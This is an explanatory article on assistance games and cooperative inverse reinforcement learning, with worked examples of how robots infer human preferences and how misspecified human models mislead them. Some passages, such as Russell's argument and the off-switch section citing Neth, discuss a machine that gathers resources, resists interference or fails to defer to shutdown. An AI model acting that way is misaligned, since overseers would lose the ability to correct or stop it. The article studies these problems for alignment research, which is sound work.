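# Assistance games and the problem of the misspecified human model

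## The problem of telling a machine to do what we mean

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing beforehand what the person wants. The machine's single fixed goal is to bring about what the person would prefer, and it has to infer those preferences from the person's behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presented the first version, and its title is also used as a name for the model. The model is the best-developed formal version of the everyday instruction "do what I mean". Critics reply that a machine can infer preferences from behaviour only if it has a model of how behaviour depends on preferences. Somebody has to get that model right, which may be no easier than stating the preferences.

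Assistance games address a problem older than computers, that of getting what we ask for rather than what we mean. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his wish was granted literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recall the myth alongside a textbook example, a vacuum-cleaning robot that earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt. The robot's best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again repeatedly. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, traces such failures to what he calls the standard model of artificial intelligence, in which people define an objective and the machine does the rest. Outside a laboratory or a game of chess, he argues, people will very seldom define the objective completely and correctly. A capable machine with a fixed but faulty objective would also have reason to gather resources and resist anyone who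 tried to interfere.

### Teitelman's "Do What I Mean"

One response is to build machines that act on what the user meant rather than on the literal instruction. Warren Teitelman, a programmer at Bolt, Beranek and Newman, did this in 1970 for Lisp, a programming language popular with artificial-intelligence researchers. He called the facility DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". He had been irritated since a compiler rejected his program ten years earlier with an error message saying that the word DIMENSION was misspelled. In *History of Interlisp* (2008), Teitelman asks why a compiler that could detect the misspelling did not accept the word and continue.

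DWIM took over when Lisp would otherwise have stopped with an error, for instance at an undefined function name. It compared the unknown word with a list of words that suited the context and measured how much they differed, allowing for common touch-typing slips such as a doubled letter, two letters in the wrong order or a missed shift key. If a single slip explained the difference, DWIM corrected the word without asking and printed a message saying so. If the match was looser, it offered the nearest word and waited for approval. When nobody was at the terminal, it eventually chose yes or no itself, based on how close the match was. Teitelman remembers users who started a computation, went for coffee and came back to find it finished, with several corrections made on the way.

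This worked because the task was narrow. According to the manual for Interlisp's *DWIM*, the facility dealt with mistakes that another Lisp programmer could have corrected without knowing what the program was for. It could not fix a program that ran smoothly but computed the wrong thing. Even within these limits, DWIM relied on assumptions about the person at the keyboard. On teletypes of the time, the left parenthesis shared a key with the figure 8, so DWIM treated a stray 8 as a possible parenthesis. DWIM had to change when keyboards with a different layout became common, according to Gabriel and Steele's *Evolution of Lisp*. Users of a rival Lisp joked that the letters stood for "Do What Teitelman Means" because they felt, "rightly or wrongly" in Gabriel and Steele's words, that the program fitted his typing mistakes and nobody else's. Teitelman's own account gives the joke some support.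 He said the idea came to him one night at a teletype whose sticking keys doubled his letters, and doubled letters are among the errors that DWIM corrected without asking.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) cites Teitelman's work as an early case of a machine that acts on the user's intent rather than the literal order. The paper aims to make this idea precise for machines that do more than correct spelling. In its example, a self-driving car should give up control when its owner takes the wheel because the car is going too fast in snow, but not when a child switches on manual mode by accident. The car may receive much the same signal in both cases, so the right response depends on what caused it.

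The general objection to "do what I mean" is that a machine cannot maximise what a person means until someone has specified how to infer it from what people do. Some rule has to turn keystrokes, orders, gestures and purchases into an estimate of intent, and determine which keystrokes were slips and which orders were mistakes. If the rule is wrong, a machine that follows it faithfully will pursue something nobody meant.

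The objection does not show that the project is hopeless. People often infer one another's intentions using imperfect rules, and DWIM was useful to many programmers despite its assumptions about keyboards. But its errors did little harm, because the user saw a message for every correction and Teitelman introduced a general undo command in the same year. How much the objection matters depends on how wrong the rule is, how much harm a wrong guess does, and whether anyone can still reverse it.

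### A person who wants coffee

An everyday example can introduce the concepts of assistance games. A woman comes into her kitchen in the morning wanting coffee, and a household robot is there to help her.

Her preferences can take the form of a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for those she likes better, such as 10 for coffee, 4 for tea and 0 for no drink. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation. Hers might be to brew coffee if there is some in the jar, to look in the cupboard if the jar is empty, and to make tea if there is no coffee there either. Planning uses the reward function and knowledge of how the kitchen works to find the policy that earns the most reward.

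*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function that the behaviour serves. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described it as the inverse of planning, which takes a reward function and produces a course of action.

The inverse problem rarely has a single answer. A woman who walks over to the coffee jar may want coffee, may want anything hot, or may need to move the jar to get at the bread. So the robot does better to give each possibility a probability. The probabilities it starts with are its *prior*, and those it holds after watching her are its *posterior*. To get the posterior, the robot uses Bayes' rule. It multiplies each possibility's prior probability by the probability of the observed behaviour if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

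Suppose the robot considers only two possibilities, that she prefers coffee or that she prefers tea, and gives each a starting probability of 50 per cent. It assumes that a coffee lover reaches for the coffee jar on nine mornings out of ten, and that a tea lover does so on two out of ten, perhaps because she has a guest or is half asleep. This morning she reaches for the coffee jar. Multiplying each starting probability by the probability of that choice gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for coffee and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for tea. After rescaling so that the two add up to 1, the probability that she prefers coffee is 0.45/0.55, or about 82 per cent. If she reaches for the coffee jar again the next morning, it rises to about 95 per cent.

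The figures of nine in ten and two in ten are the robot's *human model*, its assumption about how likely each action is, given what the person prefers. The robot did not learn them from watching her in the kitchen. Suppose the tea is on a shelf she can hardly reach, so that she would go to the coffee jar nine mornings out of ten even if she preferred tea. Her walk to the jar is then no evidence of her preference, and the robot's probability should stay at 50 per cent. A robot that still uses the old figures will go to 82, then to 95, and each further trip will make it more certain of a conclusion that the evidence does not support. Its human model is *misspecified*, meaning that it assigns wrong probabilities that more data of the same kind will not correct. The term also covers a model that leaves out the truth altogether. If she really likes hot chocolate, a robot that allows only for coffee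 and tea will never find out.

Suppose instead that the robot correctly learns that she values a cup of coffee in the morning. If it simply adopts her reward function as its own, it will want coffee for itself, but only in the sense that its objective gives a high score to that outcome. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell describes a robot that has watched someone wash and have coffee, and then goes off to wash its own face and tries to drink a cup. If only one portion of coffee were left, the robot would compete with her for it.

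Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximising the human's reward. The robot has to learn what she wants, and it gets better at its job as it learns more. It makes the coffee while she washes her face, and does not imitate her morning routine. If it turns out that she has been brewing the coffee for a lodger and never drinks it herself, the robot revises its estimate of her preferences but keeps the same objective.

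Hadfield-Menell regards this as a minor repair. He thinks the deeper fault of ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is its assumption that people act as if no robot were watching. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone how to make it. A person who knows the robot is learning will slow down, explain the steps and point out where the spare coffee is. The formal game treats such teaching as part of what both players do.

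### Russell's three principles

Stuart Russell, one of the four co-authors of the 2016 paper, put the approach to a general audience in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), in the form of three principles for the people who design machines. In substance they are these:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the outset the machine does not know for certain what those preferences are.
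3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) compared Russell's principles to the three laws of robotics that Isaac Asimov wrote for his fiction in 1942, though it considered Russell's less naive. Asimov's third law, which tells a robot to protect its own existence, helps to explain Russell's first principle. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell called such a law strictly unnecessary. A robot told to fetch someone coffee already has a reason to keep itself working, because it can't fetch the coffee if it breaks. In an earlier version of the principles, for Scientific American, Russell wrote that the machine has no purpose of its own. Human employees do have interests of their own, and economists have long studied how employers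 can still get good work from them. But as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, the conflict with a machine comes entirely from missing information. If the designers could write down the correct reward function, they could simply build it in.

This first principle assumes that there is a definite set of preferences to realise. Russell lists the open questions: how a machine should weigh different people's interests against each other, how it should decide for someone whose preferences change, and how designers can keep it from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. The basic assistance game sets these questions aside by assuming one human who has a fixed reward function and knows what it is.

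Russell expects uncertainty, the subject of the second principle, to keep the machine under control. He observes that since the 1980s researchers had accepted that a machine cannot be certain about the state of the world or the effects of its actions, yet most of them still treated its objective as known. He adds that uncertainty about the objective does not affect behaviour if it can never be reduced, because the machine can average over the possible objectives and act on the average. A robot that is 82 per cent sure the woman wants coffee, and can learn nothing more, will brew coffee just as a robot with that averaged objective would. It has a reason to ask first, or to let her overrule it, only if it might get further evidence.

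For this reason, Russell expects an uncertain machine to defer to people, even when they want to switch it off. The difficulties over shutdown and correction therefore mainly concern the second principle. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that Russell's expectation depends on strong assumptions: that the machine maximises expected utility, that it is certain it will revise its probabilities by Bayes' rule, and that it has perfect access to what people actually prefer. It is also unclear what happens to the incentive to defer once the machine has learned all it can. And the machine is uncertain only among the possibilities its designers have allowed, so the robot in the kitchen may be unsure whether someone wants coffee or tea but never consider hot chocolate.

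The third principle requires a human model, because behaviour is evidence of preferences only for an observer who assumes something about how preferences produce it. This raises the questions of what form that assumption should take, whether observation can supply it, how much damage a small error does, and whether a machine can learn the model from data. These difficulties also affect the second principle, since a machine that draws the wrong lesson from behaviour can become confident too early and stop deferring. Milli and colleagues, who include Russell and Hadfield-Menell, consider it almost certain that a robot's models of things as complex as human preferences and behaviour will be incorrect.

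Proponents and critics both accept that people cannot write down everything they want and that the human model will contain errors. In an assistance game, the designers no longer have to tell the robot that the woman wants coffee, but the robot still needs a source for the nine-in-ten and two-in-ten figures. The two sides disagree about whether uncertainty about the goal removes the need to specify what people mean or moves that need into the model of the human.

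## How an assistance game makes the human's objective the machine's goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built their game from the *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of planning. In that model, a single agent in some state chooses an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and the action. The assistance game adds a second agent, the robot, and hides part of the reward function from it. The definition has eight elements, which the kitchen example can illustrate.

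| Element | Symbol | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| World states | S | what is in the jar, the kettle and the cups |
| The human's actions | AH | reach for the jar, fill the kettle, say something |
| The robot's actions | AR | brew coffee, brew tea, wait |
| Transition probabilities | T | how likely each next state is, given the present state and both actions |
| Reward space | Θ | the possibilities the robot allows for, such as "prefers coffee" and "prefers tea" |
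| Shared reward function | R(s, aH, aR; θ) | the number that a state and a pair of actions earn if her preferences are θ |
| Prior | P0(s0, θ) | the starting probabilities of each state and each θ |
| Discount factor | γ, from 0 to 1 | how much less a cup counts if it comes later |

The game begins with a random draw of the initial state and the reward parameter θ from the prior. Only the human observes θ. Everything else is common knowledge. Both players know the prior, see the state at each step, and see each other's actions after choosing their own. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, aH, aR; θ).

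This reward counts towards the robot's total, but the robot's policy may depend only on past states and actions, not on past rewards, because a robot that could see its rewards could often work out θ from them. The total is the sum of all rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected total. The definition does not require the human to teach or the robot to learn, but both have reason to do so because a better-informed robot gets more reward for both.

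Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, had already described an assistant that shares a person's objective without being able to observe it. In their *hidden-goal Markov decision process*, a person picks a goal from a finite set, such as the dishes she might cook or the folders she might open on a computer, and then she and the assistant take turns working towards it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this as a special case of their own game, in which θ stands for a particular goal. Unlike Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Fern and colleagues make the person part of the environment, with a fixed policy that gives the probability of each action for each state and goal. The policy need not be good, but it cannot respond to what the assistant has or has not understood, so she never has a reason to teach the assistant.

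The name has shifted since 2016. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as the original name for assistance games, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses the two terms as synonyms. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell preferred to keep the older name for the simplest game in a larger family, which might also include games with several people, changing rewards or a human who cannot see everything.

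### From two players to one planner

Games in which each player has private information are usually very hard to solve. Each player has to estimate what the other has seen, what the other believes she has seen, and so on. The running time of general algorithms for such problems grows doubly exponentially. An assistance game is easier because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other does not.

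Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the two players with one imaginary coordinator, who sees what both players see but does not know θ. At each step the coordinator chooses an action for the robot and a complete rule for the human, for instance "if you want coffee, go to the jar; if you want tea, fill the kettle". The human then follows the part of the rule that matches her preferences. They prove that for any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a plan with the same expected reward, so finding the coordinator's best plan also gives the best pair of policies.

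The coordinator faces a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a planning problem for a single agent that cannot see the whole state. The full state here combines the state of the world with θ, so the number of possible states is only the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ. A standard result is that the best action in a POMDP depends on the past only through the planner's current probabilities for the hidden states. The robot can see the kitchen, so only θ is hidden. If two histories end with the same kitchen and an 82 per cent probability that she prefers coffee, the robot can act the same way in both, which means it can discard the record of her behaviour and keep the posterior. She saw everything the robot saw, so she can also work out its posterior and choose her next action accordingly.

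Discarding the record of her behaviour works only if the robot has interpreted that behaviour correctly. If its designers later discover that the tea was out of her reach, a robot that kept only the posterior cannot reinterpret last month's trips to the coffee jar.

The reduction removes an exponential factor from the size of the hidden state, but the coordinator still has many rules to choose from. With four possible human actions and two reward parameters, there are 4² = 16 rules. With ten reward parameters, there are 4¹⁰, more than a million, and the coordinator has to consider each rule in combination with each robot action.

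*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a method that avoids this problem. Planning algorithms of this type work backwards from the last step, so when they reach an earlier step they already contain the robot's intended response to everything the human might do. Since the human knows θ, the algorithm can calculate how much each of her actions is worth to her, predict which one she will take, and ignore all the other rules. In a cooking game with two ingredients and three possible recipes, the older method took 394.5 seconds and the new one took 0.11. The older method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved the game with six in about a third of a second.

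The change also relaxed the assumption that the human always takes the best action, which the 2016 solution needs to be optimal. The algorithm by Malik and colleagues needs only a function that gives the probability of each of her actions from what those actions are worth to her. For example, the function could describe a Boltzmann-rational person, who makes worse mistakes less often. The designers still have to specify this function.

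Even so, large games still cannot be solved exactly in practice. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a version in which the person's preferences may change every round, and compare a pair of learners with the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the best pair's reward, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. This is a worst-case result, so particular games may be much easier.

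### Paperclips and staples

A small example from the 2016 paper shows why the human's best policy includes teaching. A robot helps a human make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely. The human goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot sees what she made and then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

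Because the robot will get no further evidence, its best option is to act on the mean of its posterior over θ. Fifty paperclips and fifty staples are together worth exactly 50 whatever θ is. Ninety staples have a higher expected value than this if the mean is below 4/9, and ninety paperclips do if it is above 5/9.

Suppose first that she acts as if she were alone. She makes two staples when θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips when it is above. A robot that sees two staples concludes that θ lies somewhere between 0 and 1/2, with a mean of 1/4, and makes 90 more staples. She ends up with 92 of whichever item she prefers. Averaged over the prior, an item of the preferred kind is worth 3/4, so the expected total is 92 × 3/4 = 69. A robot that ignored her would make 50 of each, for an expected total of 51.5, so most of the benefit comes simply from the robot watching her.

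Acting as if she were alone gives her a worse result when she has hardly any preference. At θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so she makes two staples. The robot then makes 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.51 = 46.92. If she had given up 0.02 and made one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, for a total value of 51.

In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) explains that a human who takes the robot's response into account is in effect choosing between 92 staples, 92 paperclips and 51 of each. Ninety-two staples are worth 92(1 − θ), which equals 51 when θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. Ninety-two paperclips are worth 92θ, which equals 51 when θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these two values she should make one of each. This gains her 51 − 46 = 5 at θ = 1/2, and the gain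 falls linearly to zero at either end of the range. The average gain is therefore half of 5 × 10/92, which is 25/92 or about 0.27, and the expected total rises from 69 to about 69.27. The total would be 69.28 if the robot could read θ directly, so three possible gestures are enough to convey almost everything the robot could use.

The gain is small, but it proves the point that interested Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Even when the robot assumes, as in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, that it is watching an expert work alone, the human does better by violating that assumption. Designers should therefore expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour. In the office example, the robot's mistaken assumption happens to do no harm. The robot infers from one of each that θ is exactly 1/2, which is far too precise, but making 50 of each is still the right response.

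Teaching helps much more in other settings. The same researchers simulated a human who steers a robot around a grid with several desirable areas and then leaves it to navigate alone. An expert goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns little about the others, whereas a teacher visits more than one. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions with three features, the robot's average loss compared with a robot that knew the true reward was 11.3 after watching an expert and 0.2 after watching a teacher. With ten features, the loss fell from 16.1 to 4.3.

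In the cooking game of Malik and colleagues, the human signals her goal through a convention she shares with the robot. She wants either a sandwich, which takes one portion of meat and two of bread, or a soup, which takes meat, bread and two portions of tomatoes. The robot starts with the meat, which both recipes need. The human prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Waiting would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from it that she wants a sandwich, because she would have prepared tomatoes for soup. In experiments with different numbers of recipes, pairs that played this way always made the right dish, whereas a robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed up to half the time.

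All of these humans were simulations that followed the computed policy or a variation on it. When Malik and colleagues tested other combinations, robots working with a human who taught prepared the right recipe more than 90 per cent of the time, even if she made mistakes. With a human who acted as if alone, the figure was about 70 per cent, or about 40 per cent if she also made mistakes. The researchers' pilot study gave some encouraging signs that real people teach in this way, but they describe it as very preliminary.

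### Orders, corrections and written rewards as evidence

Preparing tomatoes is an indirect way to ask for soup. In an assistance game, the human's actions can also include speaking, pointing or taking a cup out of the robot's gripper, and the human model has to cover each of these too.

Suppose a robot assigns an 82 per cent probability to its user preferring coffee, and she then says "make tea". If it assumes that a tea lover would say this on 95 mornings out of 100 and a coffee lover on 5, perhaps for a guest, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that she prefers coffee to about 19 per cent. The robot makes tea because of what the order shows about her preferences. If the order were more likely to be a slip, it would change the robot's estimate less. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) likewise describes a person's decision to shut a machine down as evidence about what that person values.

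Writing a reward function is also a human action. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that the robot treat the written function as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations she had in mind. In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target across lawns and dirt paths. She rewards speed and penalises walking on grass. She never thinks of lava, so her function gives it no sensible value, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive through it.

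The method assumes that designers tend to write functions that work well where they tested them. The probability that Alice writes a particular function, given what she truly wants, is proportional to exp(β × V), where V is the true value of the behaviour that function produces in her test environment and β measures how good she is at writing such functions. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to compute a posterior over what she truly wants, given the function she wrote. Her test environment contained no lava, so a function that penalised lava heavily would have produced the same behaviour there as one that rewarded it. The function she wrote therefore leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was before.

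Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava, because a robot that maximises expected reward will cross if good and bad values for lava cancel out in the average of its posterior. The researchers therefore added a cautious planner that judges each part of a route by the worst reward function in a sample from the posterior. With this planner, the robot mostly avoided lava in simulation, even when it had no sensor specifically for lava, though it did worse when it relied on a classifier that could mistake lava for a familiar terrain. The researchers note that the same caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

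A machine can combine several written reward functions in the same way. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate function for each test environment, and the method treats them all as observations of a single underlying reward. In one experiment in Hadfield-Menell's thesis, thirty people wrote reward functions for five grid worlds, either one at a time or all together. When they took the grids one at a time, they finished sooner, their functions led to smaller losses in new grids, and they rated the process easier to use (5.49 against 2.35). But each participant was trying to reproduce a route shown on the screen, so the experiment tests how well people can translate a known goal into numbers, not whether they know what they want.

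### What the designers still have to supply

In each of these cases, the robot's objective refers to θ, which is whatever the human's reward parameter happens to be. The designers don't write down that the woman wants coffee or that Alice dislikes lava. Similarly, a letter addressed to "the occupant" reaches the right person even if the sender is wrong about who lives there. Referring to the human's objective without spelling it out is the scheme's main achievement as a version of "do what I mean".

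In the mathematical game, θ refers to the human's objective by definition, because the game begins by drawing θ and showing it to the human. No such draw happens in a real kitchen, where θ is a variable in a program and only the designers' assumptions connect it to a particular woman's preferences. The designers have to supply three things before the robot can learn anything about her.

The reward space may not include the human's true preferences. In the office example, a single number, θ, describes every possible preference, so each extra staple is worth as much as the last. No θ fits a woman who needs exactly ten staples, and after she has made two, the robot will make another 90. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in inverse reward design, which they do not expect to work well unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. They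 add that if their robot recorded terrain only as colour values, probably none of its available reward functions would represent the true one well.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) takes this objection further. An assistance game represents uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but it assumes she has one. If some human values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, then no common scale can rank them and there is no true θ for the robot to find. This matters little for coffee and tea, which most people can rank, but it matters more when a machine has to trade off a person's career against her friendships. A larger reward space would not solve the problem if every reward function in it still used a single scale.

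The designers must also choose the prior. Suppose the robot in the office initially believed that θ lay between 0.45 and 0.55, with all values in that range equally likely. If the human acts as if alone and makes two staples, the robot's posterior mean is 0.475. The expected value of 90 staples is then 47.25, so the robot makes 50 of each item. With the earlier uniform prior, it made 90 staples after seeing the human make two. More observations would usually reduce such a difference, but this robot gets only one.

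The remaining part is the human model, here the policy that the robot assumes the human follows. If the robot assumes she acts as if alone, seeing her make two staples puts its mean estimate of θ at 1/4. If it assumes she is teaching, the mean is about 0.22, because she would have made one of each for values close to 1/2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a woman who makes two staples only when θ is below 1/3, which puts the mean at 1/6. The robot's observation is the same in each case, and its estimate differs because the designers gave it a different model of her. Fern and colleagues state that the developer has to provide a model of the person or a means of learning one, and that the assistant is useful only if this model is reasonably accurate.

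Solving the assistance game does not remove this last requirement. The solution includes a policy for the human as well as one for the robot, but her policy describes only what she would do if she played her part perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an optimal pair of policies is the best the two can achieve if they coordinate perfectly before she learns θ. The method treats both players as if someone could program them, which the researchers call clearly infeasible for a human.

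Players who share a goal may still fail to understand each other. Hadfield-Menell gives an example in which a human demonstrates a task in a place without lava and can choose among several equally good routes. She and the machine could use her choice of route as a code for whether she likes lava. If neither expects a code, neither has a reason to start using one, so the arrangement is stable even though both would do better with a code. If they do use a code, the opposite code would work just as well, and the rules of the game don't determine which one they should adopt.

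In the office example, a robot could read two staples as a request for paperclips and two paperclips as a request for staples. If the human uses the same reversed code, the expected total is still about 68.3. If she is the teaching human described earlier, the expected total falls to about 24.8, less than half of what she would get from a robot that ignored her.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* is more hopeful. Its results suggest that a robot that expects to be taught responds more readily to people's actions, and is less prone to overconfidence, than one that takes those actions literally, even when its model of people is inaccurate. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the two players do not have to settle their policies in advance. In their repeated game, a human and an assistant who learn separately can approach the 63 per cent guarantee over many rounds, and they get there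 faster if they start with a shared table that maps sequences of the human's actions to policies for the assistant. However, the guarantee assumes that the human follows a learning algorithm the researchers wrote for her.

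## The human model: how behaviour becomes evidence about preferences

A robot in the office example that sees two staples may estimate θ at 1/4, 0.22 or 1/6, depending on the policy it assumes the human is following. Bayes' rule shows where that assumption enters. When the robot sees the human take action a in state s, it updates its probability for each possible reward parameter θ:

P(θ | s, a) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | s, θ)

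The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the robot still has to rescale the results. The first factor is the prior. The second is the human model, which gives the probability of the action if her preferences are θ. Statisticians call this the *likelihood*. After several actions, the robot multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each one.

The action appears nowhere else on the right-hand side, so behaviour can change the robot's beliefs only through the human model. If θ1 and θ2 are the only possibilities, the robot updates on the action by multiplying its prior odds of θ1 against θ2 by P(a | s, θ1)/P(a | s, θ2). If this ratio is 1, the robot learns nothing about θ from the action, even if the action is surprising.

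### Rational and Boltzmann-rational people

The simplest human model assumes perfect rationality. Let Q(s, a; θ) be the value of an action, meaning the total reward that a person with preferences θ can expect if she takes action a in state s and chooses well from then on. If k actions tie for the highest value, then

P(a | s, θ) = 1/k if a is one of those k actions, and 0 otherwise.

This model is brittle because it assigns zero probability to any choice a perfectly rational person would never make. If a coffee lover picks up the tea by mistake one morning, the robot's probability that she prefers coffee drops to zero. It stays there whatever she does later, because each update multiplies the previous probability.

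A *Boltzmann-rational* person may make any mistake, but makes costly mistakes less often:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β × Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′; θ))

The sum runs over every action a′ she could take. β measures how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect rationality. In the kitchen, coffee was worth 10 to her, tea 4 and no drink 0. With β = 0.5, she has coffee on about 95 mornings out of 100 and tea on 5, and almost never goes without a drink. With β = 0.1, she has coffee on about 52 mornings, tea on 29 and no drink on 19.

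Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe this as the most popular model of random choice in reward inference. It is also standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training chatbots in which people compare pairs of answers. With two options, the model's probability of preferring the first depends only on β times the difference in their rewards. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, say that developers typically treat β as a constant, in effect assuming that every annotator is equally reliable on every question.

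Random mistakes can even help the robot learn what a person prefers. Suppose one woman values coffee at 10 and tea at 4, and another values them at 10 and 9. If both are perfectly rational, both always have coffee, and the robot cannot tell them apart. If both are Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.5, the first has tea on about 5 mornings out of 100 and the second on about 38, so a robot that knows β can work out how strongly each prefers coffee. Chan and colleagues prove that in some choice problems, Boltzmann-rational behaviour identifies the reward parameter completely, while rational behaviour gives no information about it.

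But the Boltzmann-rational model allows for only one kind of mistake, in which a person knows the exact value of every action but fails to choose the best one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that this leaves out bounded rationality, the limits on what people can work out.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that shows how much the choice of human model can matter. People watched animations of a figure in a maze trying to reach one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors that opened with single-use keys. In one animation the figure set off for the red gem, used a key on the first door without collecting the two other keys it needed, and got stuck at the second. The observers recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened.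 Under the Boltzmann model, the probability that it wanted the red gem fell at that moment and the probability that it wanted the yellow one rose, because the yellow gem was the only one it could still reach. The model is built on the assumption that the figure knows the value of every position, and such a figure would hardly ever lock itself out.

The researchers' model, in which the figure plans only a few steps ahead, closely matched people's judgements across all 16 animations (correlation 0.87). The Boltzmann model matched people's judgements slightly better when the figure had only taken a few false steps. It seems to describe slips fairly well but bad plans poorly.

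### A patient who refuses a test

Suppose a machine that assists a clinic must estimate whether a patient values her health. It starts with a probability of 1/2 that she does, and she then refuses a medical test. Its designers could have given it either of two human models. In model A, she is well informed and would refuse with probability 0.1 if she values her health and 0.8 if she does not. In model B, she may have a false belief about the test, such as that it is dangerous, and would refuse with probability 0.7 if she values her health and 0.8 if she does not.

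| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of refusing if she values her health | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Probability of refusing if she does not | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Probability that she values her health, after one refusal | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| After five refusals | 0.00003 | 0.34 |
| After seven refusals and three acceptances | 0.00004 | 0.57 |

After one refusal, the probability that she cares about her health is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 0.11, under model A and 0.7/(0.7 + 0.8), or about 0.47, under model B. Each further refusal divides the odds that she cares by 8 under model A, but only by about 1.14 under model B. After five independent refusals, a machine using model A puts the probability that she cares at almost zero.

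Suppose model B is correct and she does value her health. Out of ten offers, she will refuse about seven and accept about three. Under model B, these ten responses raise the probability that she values her health to 0.57, and with more offers it will slowly approach 1. Under model A, the same responses lower the probability to about 1 in 23,000, and further offers will tend to lower it more, so additional data make a machine that uses model A more certain of a false conclusion.

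Both calculations treat the refusals as independent. If the same false belief caused them all, five refusals are hardly more informative than one, and the probability under model B should stay close to 0.47. A designer who allows for false beliefs but assumes they arise independently each time will still let the machine become too confident.

People who share a misconception cause the same difficulty as one person who repeats it. Horter and colleagues cite the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's puzzle about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most people judge it more probable that Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. They must be wrong, because every bank teller who is active in the movement is also a bank teller. Asking more annotators would not cancel out the error, because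 most of them would make the same one.

Their remedy is to lower β for an individual comparison when a language model judges that the person's choice probably reflects a bias. As β approaches zero, the probability of either choice approaches one half whatever the rewards are, so the comparison stops counting as evidence. The researchers report that this reduced bias in the trained model even when biased choices outnumbered sound ones by three to one, though they had generated those choices artificially. A lower β can only weaken evidence, so it cannot turn a refusal into a sign that the patient values her health. Somebody also still has to decide which choices are biased.

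### Errors about actions, information and plans

The two models of the patient differ in what they assume she knows. Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe three things a machine can get wrong about a person: what she knows, which actions she can take, and what long-term plans she has.

If a machine's model wrongly assumes that someone could have done something, the machine may infer that she strongly preferred not to do it, just as the robot in the kitchen inferred that she did not want the tea on the high shelf. Learning from recordings also requires deciding what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a film in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values is a contentious question about mental processes. Labelling it as an ordinary action assumes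 that it does, and the learning algorithm cannot check this assumption because it never observes the mental processes.

The machine can misread a person's preferences if it is wrong about what she knows. For example, someone may walk to a cafe for a drink, unaware that it has already closed. If the machine assumes that she knew, it will infer that she wanted something else, such as a walk. Similarly, someone who takes a drug that does not work may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

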